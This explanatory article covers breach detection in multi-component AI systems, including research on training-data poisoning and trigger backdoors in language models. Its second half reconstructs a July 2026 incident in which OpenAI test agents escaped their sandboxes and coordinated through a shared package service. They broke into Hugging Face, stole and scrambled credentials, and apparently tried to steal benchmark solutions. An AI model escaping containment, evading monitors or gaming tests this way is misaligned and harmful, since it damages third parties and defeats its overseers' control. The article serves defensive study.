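# Detecting breaches in large AI systems with many components, many points of entry and delayed data

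## Why a breach of a many-part AI system is hard to see

Most AI systems in commercial or military use have many parts. Pipelines collect data, a model learns from it, and programs called agents use the model to choose and carry out actions. Outside suppliers, software packages, sensors and network links connect and supply the other parts. A breach, or compromise, is unauthorised access to any of these parts or unauthorised alteration of one. Breach detection means recognising that a breach has occurred, ideally in time to limit the damage.

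Security engineers have worked on automatic tools for detecting breaches since about 1980. Breaches are harder to detect in large AI systems because these systems take in a lot of material from strangers and nobody can specify in advance what a model's correct output should be. As in any large network, attacks are also rare compared with harmless events, some components keep poor records, and many records arrive late.

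### An example system and its points of entry

A hypothetical parcel company uses AI to plan deliveries and answer customers. It downloads a general-purpose language model from a public repository and trains it further on web pages about roads, old customer messages and drivers' reports. It then runs the model on rented servers. Three agents use the model: one reads customers' emails, one looks up and changes orders in a database, and one writes and runs short scripts that re-plan the routes. An outside supplier operates the chat window on the company's website and holds a credential (a password, key or token that lets a person or program use a service) for the order database. The vans send their positions over the mobile network.

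Each separately run part of the system is a component, and each component sends telemetry (logs, network records and transcripts of what the agents did) to a small monitoring team. A point of entry is any place where an outsider can put data, code or commands into the system, and this modest company has at least eight.

| Component | What it does | How an outsider could get in |
|---|---|---|
| Data intake | Collects web pages, messages and reports for training | Publish or edit a page that the collector will copy |
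| Downloaded model | Supplies general language ability | Upload a tampered model file to the repository |
| Training | Fits the model to the company's work | Alter the stored training data |
| Software packages | Run the training, the model and the agents | Publish a malicious package under a trusted name |
| Agents and tools | Read email, change orders, run scripts | Send an email with instructions aimed at the agent |
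| Chat supplier | Answers customers and queries the order database | Break into the supplier and use its credential |
| Van sensors | Report position | Forge readings or deceive the sensor physically |
| Network links | Carry data between the other parts | Intercept or alter the traffic |

Some of these entry points cost little to exploit. Lists of web images for training often link to expired domains, and anyone who buys one controls what is later downloaded from it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) estimates in *AI Data Security* (2025) that poisoning a dataset this way costs roughly $1,000 in many instances and as little as $60 in some.

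Attackers have also used models and packages. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public repository. The files exploited a weakness to run an attacker's code on the machine that loaded them. In late 2022 somebody uploaded a package called torchtriton to Python's public index, using the same name as a real component of the machine-learning framework PyTorch. The standard installer gave priority to the public copy, which collected usernames, environment variables and files and sent them out. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the US, argue that ordinary intrusion is often a more practical way to harm an AI component than the mathematical attacks in the academic literature if the attacker already has network access.

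An attacker can also chain weaknesses in different layers. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine several models with databases, tools and hardware, outlines one such chain. A crafted prompt triggers a bug in a software library. The bug causes rapid, repeated access to the memory next to the model's parameters, which can flip bits in the parameters and make the model give wrong answers. This attack is hypothetical, assembled from published ones, and no defender has reported it in the wild. It could be hard to see because one team might have the strange prompt, another the software error and a third the wrong answer, and none of them would have much reason to contact the others.

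### Breach, fault and drift

Suppose the parcel company's route agent begins to send vans on long detours. Any of three causes could produce the same detours. An intruder may have altered the map data. A software update may have introduced a bug, which would be a fault, meaning that a component failed without an outsider's involvement. Or the roads may have changed since the model was trained, which would be drift, a growing difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives.

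A US National Academies committee that advised the Air Force on testing AI found no standard definition for this sort of damage, so it wrote one. Its report, *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), defines "AI corruption" as deliberate or accidental interference with an AI-enabled system's data, software or hardware that has one of three effects: the system gives missing, inaccurate or misleading results; its users lose some or all use of it; or it exposes hidden information from the AI component's training or configuration.

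This definition identifies corruption by its effect, so it covers both fog on a camera and a break-in at the server. That suits testers, who need to know whether the system performs, whatever the cause. It is less useful to people who hunt intruders, because it includes accidents and excludes some breaches. For example, a thief who uses the chat supplier's credential to copy the parcel company's customer addresses, and changes nothing, has committed a breach without corrupting the AI. To call something a breach, a defender has to establish who acted and with what authority, and can rarely do so from the system's output alone.

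NSA offers operators a rule of thumb for telling drift from poisoning, the deliberate corruption of data. If performance changes gradually, drift is the more likely cause; if it changes abruptly and dramatically, an attack is more likely. A sudden change is therefore a reason to investigate, but it can have a harmless cause. NSA's own examples include a data pipeline that switches from miles to kilometres, which would shift every distance in the parcel company's system overnight, and a merger, after which staff use data in new ways that an AI system might mistake for a threat. The National Academies also warn that an adversary can make a deployed model drift in the adversary's favour by manipulating the data on which it retrains. An attacker who did this slowly would produce the kind of gradual change that operators following the rule would attribute to ordinary drift.

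People who run these systems report the same difficulty. Shukla, Parada and Pearlson, in *Trusting the Needle in the Haystack*, interviewed 20 developers, managers, security experts and others at 15 organisations. One interviewee had been working on how an operator should tell whether the system is "just acting up" or under attack. This is hard because companies buy machine learning to find patterns they did not expect, so an unexpected answer is a poor warning sign. Interviewees also said that too much data arrives too fast for anyone to check it properly first. The study is small and did not measure how often operators guess wrong.

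### The main kinds of detector

Because output is weak evidence, defenders also monitor activity, mostly with four kinds of detector. Signature detection compares activity with a list of known attack patterns, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file. Anomaly detection models the normal behaviour of a user, machine or program and flags departures from it. Permission rules define what each component may do and flag or block everything else, such as an email-reading agent's attempt to run a downloaded script. Planted markers, or canary tokens, are unique baits, such as a fake credential, that no honest user has reason to touch, so their use or appearance elsewhere shows that data has leaked.

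In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) notes that signature detection catches known attacks quickly but has trouble with new ones. He adds that anomaly detection can catch new attacks, but a patient intruder can train the detector to treat hostile activity as normal. Anomaly detection is even harder with AI agents, because an agent's normal behavior varies with every request it receives.

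Permission rules can be written without knowing how an attack will work. Zero trust, a design in which every user and program must prove its authority at each access, applies these rules throughout a system. The rules are of little use against an intruder who uses a stolen credential only for what it allows. A marker planted to detect intruders rarely causes false alarms, but it can't detect an intruder who never touches it.

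### Rare attacks and many false alarms

Suppose the parcel company's components generate 10 million events a day, of which 100 are hostile. A detector catches 99% of the hostile events. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless events that it flags, is 0.1%. By most standards this is a very good detector. The chance that a given alert is real is

(0.99 × 100) ÷ (0.99 × 100 + 0.001 × 9,999,900) ≈ 99 ÷ 10,099 ≈ 1%.

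The monitoring team receives about 99 true alerts and 10,000 false ones a day. Somebody must triage them, which means deciding which deserve investigation. At five minutes per alert, this would take about 840 hours, or the full shifts of more than a hundred people.

The mistake of judging a detector by its accuracy and forgetting how rare attacks are is the base-rate fallacy of Axelsson's title. His argument is an application of Bayes' theorem. Write I for an intrusion and A for an alarm:

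P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) ÷ [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)].

When the probability of an intrusion, P(I), is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends mainly on the false-alarm rate, P(A | not I). Axelsson applied the formula to a small office network that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, 66% of alarms are real. If detection falls to 70%, that share drops only to about 58%. If the false-alarm rate rises to one per 1,000, the share falls to around 2%, even with perfect detection.

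The same is true of the parcel company. Raising its detection rate from 99% to 100% would add one true alert per day. For even half of its alerts to be real, the company would have to cut false alarms a hundredfold, to about one per 100,000 harmless events.

It is less certain how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. He concluded that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half of its alarms were false. He also assumed the number of daily intrusions, but the argument still holds with other numbers as long as attacks stay rare. He expected the ratio to worsen as faster computers produced more records.

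Detection is easier than this arithmetic implies, for two reasons. One intrusion usually produces several hostile events, and the team needs to recognise only one of them to start looking. Combining detectors also reduces false alerts. If a tool raised an alert only when two independent detectors flagged the same event, the parcel company's false alerts would fall from 10,000 a day to about 10, and the team would still be alerted to 98 of the 100 hostile events. Nine in ten alerts would be real. In practice, detectors are never fully independent, since a harmless software update that triggers one tends to trigger another. Defenders still invest in correlation, the joining of signals from different components into one account of an intrusion, because of the possible gain. Correlation works only if both signals exist and a tool can match them.

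### Gaps in the record

An intrusion might enter by email, pass through the email agent to the order agent, reach the database and leave over a network link, crossing five components. If each component has a 95% chance of having kept usable logs, independently of the others, the chance of a complete record of the intrusion is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. That chance falls to about 60% for a path through ten components and 36% for twenty.

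A single gap in the middle of the record can be enough to hide a breach, because the team sees a strange email and an unusually large data transfer but has nothing to connect the two. A log can also be useless if it lacks key details, for example if it records that the route agent ran a script but doesn't include the script.

The 77% figure assumes that the five components lose logs independently, which is a weak assumption. If all five send their logs through one collector, they will mostly lose them together. Complete records then become more common than 77%, but when the collector fails, the team has no logs for any part of the path. Intruders make complete records less common, because they can delete logs or prefer components that keep few. Some records are missing because the parcel company never held them. The chat supplier holds its own logs, and if a stranger edited a web page before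 the system copied it, the company has no record of the edit.

### Three different delays

Even when records exist, they may arrive too late. Defenders most want to shorten the detection delay, which is the time from the first unauthorised act to the moment a defender recognises it as a breach. The security industry calls this dwell time. The scoping delay follows, and lasts until the defender knows what and whom the breach reached. Three other kinds of delay can lengthen these two, and they need different remedies.

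Telemetry delay, the time from an event to the arrival of its record at the monitor, can be long even at large, well-run suppliers. For core Microsoft 365 services, such as email and file storage, Microsoft typically makes audit records available 60 to 90 minutes after an event, but does not guarantee a time. An intruder with a working credential can copy a great deal of data in an hour, before the monitor receives any record of it.

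Data staleness is the age of operational data, such as a sensor reading, when the system uses it. If a van travels at 60 kilometres an hour and the route agent uses a position that is 40 seconds old, the van is already about 670 metres further on. Faster telemetry would not fix this, since the position would be stale even if the log of the agent's decision reached the monitoring team instantly. Staleness makes a breach harder to detect because a stale position contradicts fresher data from elsewhere, just as a forged position does.

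Dormancy is the longest of the three. An attacker plants poisoned data that takes effect months later, after a developer has trained a model on it and deployed the model. Such data can create a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until a particular trigger appears in its input and then do what the attacker chose.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to change a language model's behavior. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data, each with a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. One hundred documents were not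 enough. With 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

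Gibberish is a mild harm, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor, which switched the model from English to German.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether the effects of poisoned training data survive later clean training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. Then they put each model through entirely clean instruction, preference and reinforcement training to make an agent that operates a computer by typed commands. The most effective poison was ordinary-looking prose. One document, written as a routine note on a software change, mentioned that a certain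 file path now requires a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's address.

Right after the first stage of training, the models seldom issued the malicious command because they had not yet learned the format in which an agent takes requests. The developer's own clean instruction training then made the backdoor effective. Hu and colleagues gave the finished 4-billion-parameter agent requests that mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic", trying each request 32 times. The agent issued the malicious command at least once for 92.7% of these requests, but never for a standard set of clean requests. General test scores after the first stage did not reveal the backdoor either, since poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5% and the unpoisoned one averaged 58.3%.

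The result has several limits. A 0.1% share came to roughly half a million documents, far more than 250. When the team used only 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of requests, and that figure comes from a single training run. The malicious command was always the same string, and the models were far smaller than commercial ones.

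Studies conflict on how model size affects poisoning. Hu and colleagues found that the success rate rose with size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% across their three models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse when the poison was comments in public web discussions that favoured one answer over another. After instruction training, its smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the induced preference, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. The results may differ because further training affects a general preference differently from a fixed response to a trigger. Nobody has published an experiment that would settle the question for models of commercial size.

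The parcel company could only partly test its model for backdoors before using it. The National Academies call it "intractable" to test against all possible triggers. There are about 141 trillion strings of ten lower-case letters alone, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than four years. A trigger can also be longer, or can be an image or a type of file path. The committee recommends making such attacks hard to carry out. For attacks that degrade performance, it also recommends monitors that check the AI component while it runs. Testers can then simulate a backdoor and see whether the monitor detects it. Hu and colleagues also favor watching what the agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent must eventually issue a command, and a permission rule can stop a download-and-run command even if no one knows what set it off.

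### Joining signals that arrive late

Telemetry delay does the most harm to correlation, the technique meant to reduce the team's false alarms. Suppose the email agent reads a message with hidden instructions at 10:00, and the order agent exports the customer table at 10:02. Either event alone might be innocent. The parcel company's monitoring tool joins two signals only if they arrive within 15 minutes of each other. The email record takes 1 minute to arrive and the database record takes 45, so they reach the tool 46 minutes apart, at 10:01 and 10:47, and the tool never joins them. The team is left with two weak alerts among ten thousand, even though both detectors worked and neither log was lost.

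Even a rule about a single event can fail this way. Microsoft's *Handle ingestion delay in scheduled analytics rules* describes a rule in the company's security product Sentinel that runs every five minutes and examines events from the previous five. If an event happens at 10:04 and its record arrives at 10:06, the 10:05 run is too early to find the record and the 10:10 run looks back only to 10:05, so the rule raises no alert. A seven-minute look-back catches the event, but successive runs then overlap and count other events twice, so the operator must add a condition that each run accept only records that have arrived since the last one. This approach requires knowing the delay of each data source beforehand.

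The general remedy is to order records by when the events happened, not when the records arrived, and to wait for late records before deciding. With that rule, the parcel company's tool would place the email and the export two minutes apart and link them. But it could not do so before 10:47, and a tool that allows for slower sources has to wait even longer.

Google's *Understand rule detection delays* shows how late records can delay detection by hours. Google's Security Operations product groups events by when they happened and re-runs its multi-event rules about four hours after the first pass to include records that arrived late. In Google's example, two related events occur at 9:03 and 9:05 a.m., and the record of the first arrives an hour late. The detection appears at around 2 p.m., about five hours after the events. Rules that look for something missing, such as an export with no matching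 approval, wait at least an hour in case the missing record is late.

Single-event rules in the same product typically run within five minutes of a record's arrival. The quick alerts therefore come from isolated events, where the false-alarm problem is most severe, and the more trustworthy alerts from joined events come later. Running both, as Google does, gives defenders an early alert they can't rely on and a later one that can correct it.

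Ordering records by event time also works only if the recorded times are right. Google's product treats a timestamp without a time zone as universal time, so a record from the US east coast that arrives within five minutes can appear five hours late. Smaller errors are harder to spot. If the parcel company's database clock runs three minutes slow, it stamps the 10:02 export as 9:59. The export then seems to come before the email that caused it, and an investigator could reasonably rule the email out.

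Leslie Lamport's 1978 paper, *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, addresses how to order events in a system whose parts keep separate clocks. Better synchronisation reduces the error between clocks but doesn't remove it, and the clocks can't reliably order two events that are closer together than that error. A path of possible influence between the events can establish their order. Event A came before event B if A happened earlier in the same process, if A was the sending of a message and B was its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from A to B. Lamport called two events concurrent if no such chain connects them in either direction.

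Lamport also gave a way to number events consistently with this order. Each process keeps a counter and increases it at every event. It attaches the current value to each message it sends, and the receiver moves its own counter past that value. If one event could have influenced another, its number is lower, but a lower number does not prove that it could have.

The parcel company should therefore record the links between events as well as their times. If the email agent attaches an identifier to every request it makes, and the order agent and the database copy that identifier into their logs, an investigator can trace the export back to the email even if the clocks were wrong. These links can be used to build a provenance graph, which shows which process, file, message or agent affected which other. Every component on the path, including the supplier's, has to preserve the identifier, because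 the chain breaks if even one drops it.

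## Hugging Face and OpenAI, July 2026: one intrusion seen from both ends

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the company that runs the public repository of models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI had set the agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents escaped from their test environment through previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They then entered Hugging Face using datasets made to exploit unsafe handling in its dataset-processing pipeline. Both companies concluded that the agents were trying to cheat by stealing the test's solutions.

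Two companies therefore had a chance to detect the same intrusion, one at its source and one at its target, and both have published dated accounts. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and a much longer technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI published a technical report in late August. All times below are in UTC.

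### OpenAI's early signals

OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, isolated environments with restricted internet access, and meant each run to be separate. But many of the agents used the same credential to reach the package service, a copy of Artifactory. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service held what OpenAI calls a "message board".

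On 26 May agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. OpenAI reports that around the same time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw disallowed internet access. The report doesn't mention any response. So more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, people at OpenAI had seen the two behaviours that mattered most in July.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next signal came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, the systematic probing of a network for services that accept connections. The on-call responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, but they advised that the run did not need to stop.

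OpenAI does not give their reasons. One likely reason is that an ExploitGym run is supposed to produce attacks. A port sweep is routine in a hacking test, though it would be suspicious in an ordinary office, where few honest users need one. The test may have seemed enough to explain the sweep, even though it didn't settle whether the agents had permission to probe that particular network.

The agents kept Artifactory under heavy load, and the service failed late on 4 July. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorised user account, plugins that could run commands, and altered settings. Together, these meant the agents had taken over the service. The responders opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt copy came online at 01:16 on 6 July, and OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory.

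By then on-call staff had known about the message board for eight days, but OpenAI says its existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. OpenAI traces the July escape to a separate flaw.

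The repair addressed the flaw that the agents had exploited in June, but not their repeated search for ways out. Only someone who knew what had happened on all three dates, 26 May, 27 June and 5 July, could have recognised that pattern. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Somebody at OpenAI looked at the activity on all three occasions, so "failed to act" fits the evidence better than "missed".

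### The weekend at Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, an agent obtained the secrets stored on one of Hugging Face's production machines, and at 16:07 an agent ran its first command on a production machine. By 22:43, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents had used a single stolen credential to gain administrator rights over several of the company's clusters, which are groups of servers managed as units.

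Hugging Face had a detection system designed for scattered signals like these. Several security tools monitor running programs and logs, and a language model triages their telemetry, a job that would take more than a hundred people at the parcel company. The system also correlates signals from different sources, and Hugging Face says that correlation exposed the compromise.

But the system did not promptly alert a person. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary of the technical timeline, explains that the system connected the signals as parts of an attack but underrated its seriousness, so it did not page the on-call team. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, calls this "an escalation bug, not a blind spot". noze concludes from the same timeline that nothing connected the signals during the attack. Hugging Face's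 disclosure fits ZenML's account better.

Rating the severity of an attack is also a detection problem, so the base-rate arithmetic applies to it. A low threshold for paging staff brings more false alarms, while a high one can let a real attack run all weekend. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't include a false-alarm rate for its triage, so outsiders can't tell whether a lower threshold would have been practical.

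After the intrusion, the company changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change alone would not have helped in July, because the system had rated the signal too low. ZenML lists two other measures that address the rating. Certain patterns of behaviour now raise a critical alert, and a new tool flags credentials used from an unexpected place.

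Weekend cover also mattered at OpenAI, where all three monitoring alerts came at weekends. The port sweep alert came on a Saturday, and the alerts of 5 and 19 July came on Sundays. OpenAI does not attribute any of its delay to this.

Some outsiders think that ordinary network monitoring would have been enough to detect the attack. OpenNMS (2026), which makes such software, argues that almost every step of the attack left a trace on the network and that collecting data is of little use unless someone is alerted. Its main example is the 181 machines it says the agent added to Hugging Face's network, which a simple rule about unexpected growth could have caught.

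The general argument fits what happened at Hugging Face, but the example is weaker than it looks. Hatagale describes 181 enrolments by the agent, whereas noze describes 181 devices that were already on the private network and that the agent could reach. If noze is right, there would have been no sudden growth in the number of devices. The agent also joined with a key meant for automated build jobs. Such jobs can start and stop many short-lived machines a day, so a rule that flags new machines might have produced many false alarms.

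### Recovering 17,600 actions

The agents had run much of their campaign from a "launchpad", a server for testing code that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' own logs from that server, and these became the basis of the investigation. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's account of how investigators mapped the log entries to commands and test submissions, then correlated them with the company's own records from its dataset-processing machines and public interface.

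A line in the agents' log shows that an agent attempted something, and a matching line in Hugging Face's log shows that the attempt reached its systems. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions taken between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, which left fewer items to interpret.

noze gives the number of actions for each day.

| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
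|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escape and setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spread through Hugging Face's clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access, cleaning up |

Most of the actions failed or led nowhere. Hatagale counts only 56 that copied data out, about 0.3% of the total. In an extract in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company explains that the successful path was hidden among thousands of failed attempts. The failures gave Hugging Face more signals, which usually helps defenders, but they also made it harder to work out which signals mattered.

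Reading the full log by hand was impractical, so Hugging Face ran language-model agents over it. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company estimates that this took hours rather than the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried to reconstruct the attack with hosted models, which meant giving them large amounts of real attack code. The models' safety guardrails blocked many of these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. Hugging Face ran it on its own servers, so the attack data and the stolen credentials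 stayed inside the company.

GLM-5.2 also helped investigators find stolen secrets that an ordinary search of the logs had missed. That search found only about a quarter of the secrets, because the agents had split up, compressed and scrambled much of what they stole. The agents had leaked their scrambling key in the same logs, and once the model recovered it, the investigators could read the rest. The company needed the full list to know which credentials to replace, so without the key it might have left many stolen ones in use.

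Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a model that they can run themselves. It adds that this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Attackers could easily get around a guardrail that accepted any user's claim to be investigating a breach. Still, the refusals hindered a victim during an emergency, while the attacking agents were running with deliberately reduced safeguards. How much time the victim lost to the refusals is unknown.

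### What the logs could establish

The logs clearly showed the extent of some of the damage. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to hold challenges and solutions for ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. According to noze, the agents read an internal database but did not write to it, and records of network traffic ruled out bulk copying. The company's published software still matched its expected digital fingerprints, which is strong evidence that the agents had not tampered with it.

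*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't mean that nothing left the environment. OpenAI's later report lists four private code repositories that the agents downloaded from Hugging Face. The full history of one of them was part of what the report calls "large-scale exfiltration" from the company's cloud storage.

The two companies' accounts also disagree in places, including on when agents gained full control of the launchpad. By Hugging Face's timeline, as noze summarises it, agents were running commands there with full control from 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI dates the first command there to 08:30 and the first confirmed full control to 11:34. Hugging Face's earlier time is probably the better one, because it had logs from the launchpad itself. Still, a gap of more than seven hours over full control is strange,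 given that both the source and the victim had weeks to investigate.

The accounts also differ on source code. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches (separate working copies) in its code repositories. OpenAI reports that agents modified a private repository and proposed a change, and that the branch was later deleted without entering the product. The review may have covered only what remained after the deletion. In both accounts, no altered code reached users.

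Hugging Face could not tell from its own evidence who was behind the attack. Its disclosure of 16 July described an autonomous agent system driven by an unknown language model. Its logs could not prove a motive either, and the later timeline presents the attempt to cheat as an inference. OpenAI had better evidence of motive because it held the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. Three outside researchers examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days and described their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

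The count of 17,600 covers only the actions that investigators could recover, and they could read only most of the scrambled material. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, has separate evidence from two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents were storing tools and stolen data. Its monitoring found the repositories during the incident, and it later analysed more than 500 files from them. HiddenLayer describes both companies' accounts as thorough, but says they were reconstructed from what the intrusion happened to leave in logging systems.

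### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI learned of the break-in from the news and did not yet know that the intruder was its own test. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, it contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data.

On 19 July at 12:03, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving accounts and permissions connected with Artifactory. The agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, in activity separate from the Hugging Face break-in. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents read 956 secrets from a credential store. These included credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, which an intruder could in principle use to interfere with monitoring.

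On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own breach. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI realised the two incidents were one. Hugging Face added that it had found OpenAI's Artifactory address and the same account on the outside service during its own investigation.

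The stolen credentials worked like accidental canary tokens, because the same unusual strings appeared in two separate investigations and linked them. The Artifactory address, which Hugging Face also had, could have provided another link. If Hugging Face had already found it by 17 July, when OpenAI first got in touch, the companies might have made the connection three days sooner by comparing technical evidence. But OpenAI was asking about its own data, so neither company had an obvious reason to compare evidence.

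### The delays, side by side

The table sets the main events at the two companies next to each other.

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet at 18:24; a team sees such activity around this time | Agents create a repository with an exposed user credential |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over Artifactory at 20:15 | |
| 27 June | Port-sweep alert; responders let the run continue | |
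| 4–5 July | Artifactory fails; responders open an incident at 19:50 on 5 July | |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again at 00:06 | |
| 11 July | | Agents obtain production secrets at 04:38 and run commands from 16:07 |
| 13 July | | Security team cuts network access; last recovered action at 14:14 |
| 16–17 July | Asks whether its own data is affected | Discloses the breach, attacker unknown |
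| 19 July | Alert at 12:03; responders start stopping runs at 17:37 | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials | Confirms that it has already replaced two of them |

Each detection delay depends on which event counts as the first unauthorised act and which counts as recognition.

| Breach and defender | Starting event | Recognition | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face | Secrets obtained, 11 July, 04:38 | Before the last action, 13 July, 14:14 | At most 2 days 10 hours |
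| Artifactory, OpenAI | Administrator rights, 26 June, 20:15 | Incident opened, 5 July, 19:50 | 9 days |
| Artifactory, OpenAI | First internet access, 26 May, 18:24 | Incident opened, 5 July, 19:50 | 40 days |
| Second escape, OpenAI | Internet access, 8 July, 00:06 | Alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 11½ days |
| Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI | Secrets obtained, 11 July, 04:38 | Link to Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 to 10 days |

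Hugging Face's figure is an upper limit, because its team must have recognised the breach before it cut network access. Counting from the first recovered action on 9 July would give about four and a half days, but the early actions took place on other companies' systems, where Hugging Face could not see them. The start could be even earlier, because agents had used exposed Hugging Face user credentials in May, although OpenAI found no evidence linking that activity to the July break-in. Requests with a valid credential would probably have looked to Hugging Face like an ordinary customer's.

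The opposite objection applies to OpenAI's 40-day figure, which could be called too long because a team saw disallowed internet access around 26 May. If seeing the activity counted as recognising a breach, the delay would be close to zero. Under the definition used here, seeing it doesn't count because nobody treated the activity as a breach. For the same reason, the definition excludes 27 June, when responders understood much of what the agents were doing within about a day of the agents gaining administrator rights.

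Hugging Face took longer to scope the breach than to detect it. On 16 July it was still assessing whether the breach had affected customers or partners, and it published the list of five datasets on 27 July, about two weeks after it had expelled the intruder. OpenAI was still scoping the breach well after 20 July. It had shut down the workloads of the model family involved by 23 July, but on 29 July it found one more copy running.

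### Missing signals or unjoined ones?

The delays could have happened because the defenders had no signals, or because nobody connected the signals they had. Most of the records existed. OpenAI later compiled a table of events, timed to the minute, that goes back to 20 April. At Hugging Face, the scrambled traffic had been in the logs all along, although no one could read its contents until GLM-5.2 recovered the key.

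OpenAI's delay up to 7 July fits the second explanation fairly well. An internal team saw the agents' behaviour in May, on-call responders investigated the port sweep in June, and responders found the takeover in July. The signals came 32 days and then 8 days apart, so a correlation tool that joins events within minutes or hours of each other would not have connected them. That would have required a person who remembered the earlier signals or a case file kept open for weeks.

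Neither explanation fits the responders of 27 June. They knew about the port sweep, the message board and the route into the network, and they connected all three to ExploitGym, but they judged that the run could continue. Hugging Face's system made a similar mistake two weeks later, when it correlated the signals but rated the result too low. Both failures came after correlation, in judging how serious the activity was.

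From 8 to 19 July, the problem looks more like a lack of signals, or at least of alerts. OpenAI's report mentions no alert between the second escape and 19 July, even though agents were using Artifactory to communicate and to reach outside services. Some useful evidence existed, but no monitor covered it. OpenAI had monitored chains of thought mainly for its internal coding agents and much less for research runs like these.

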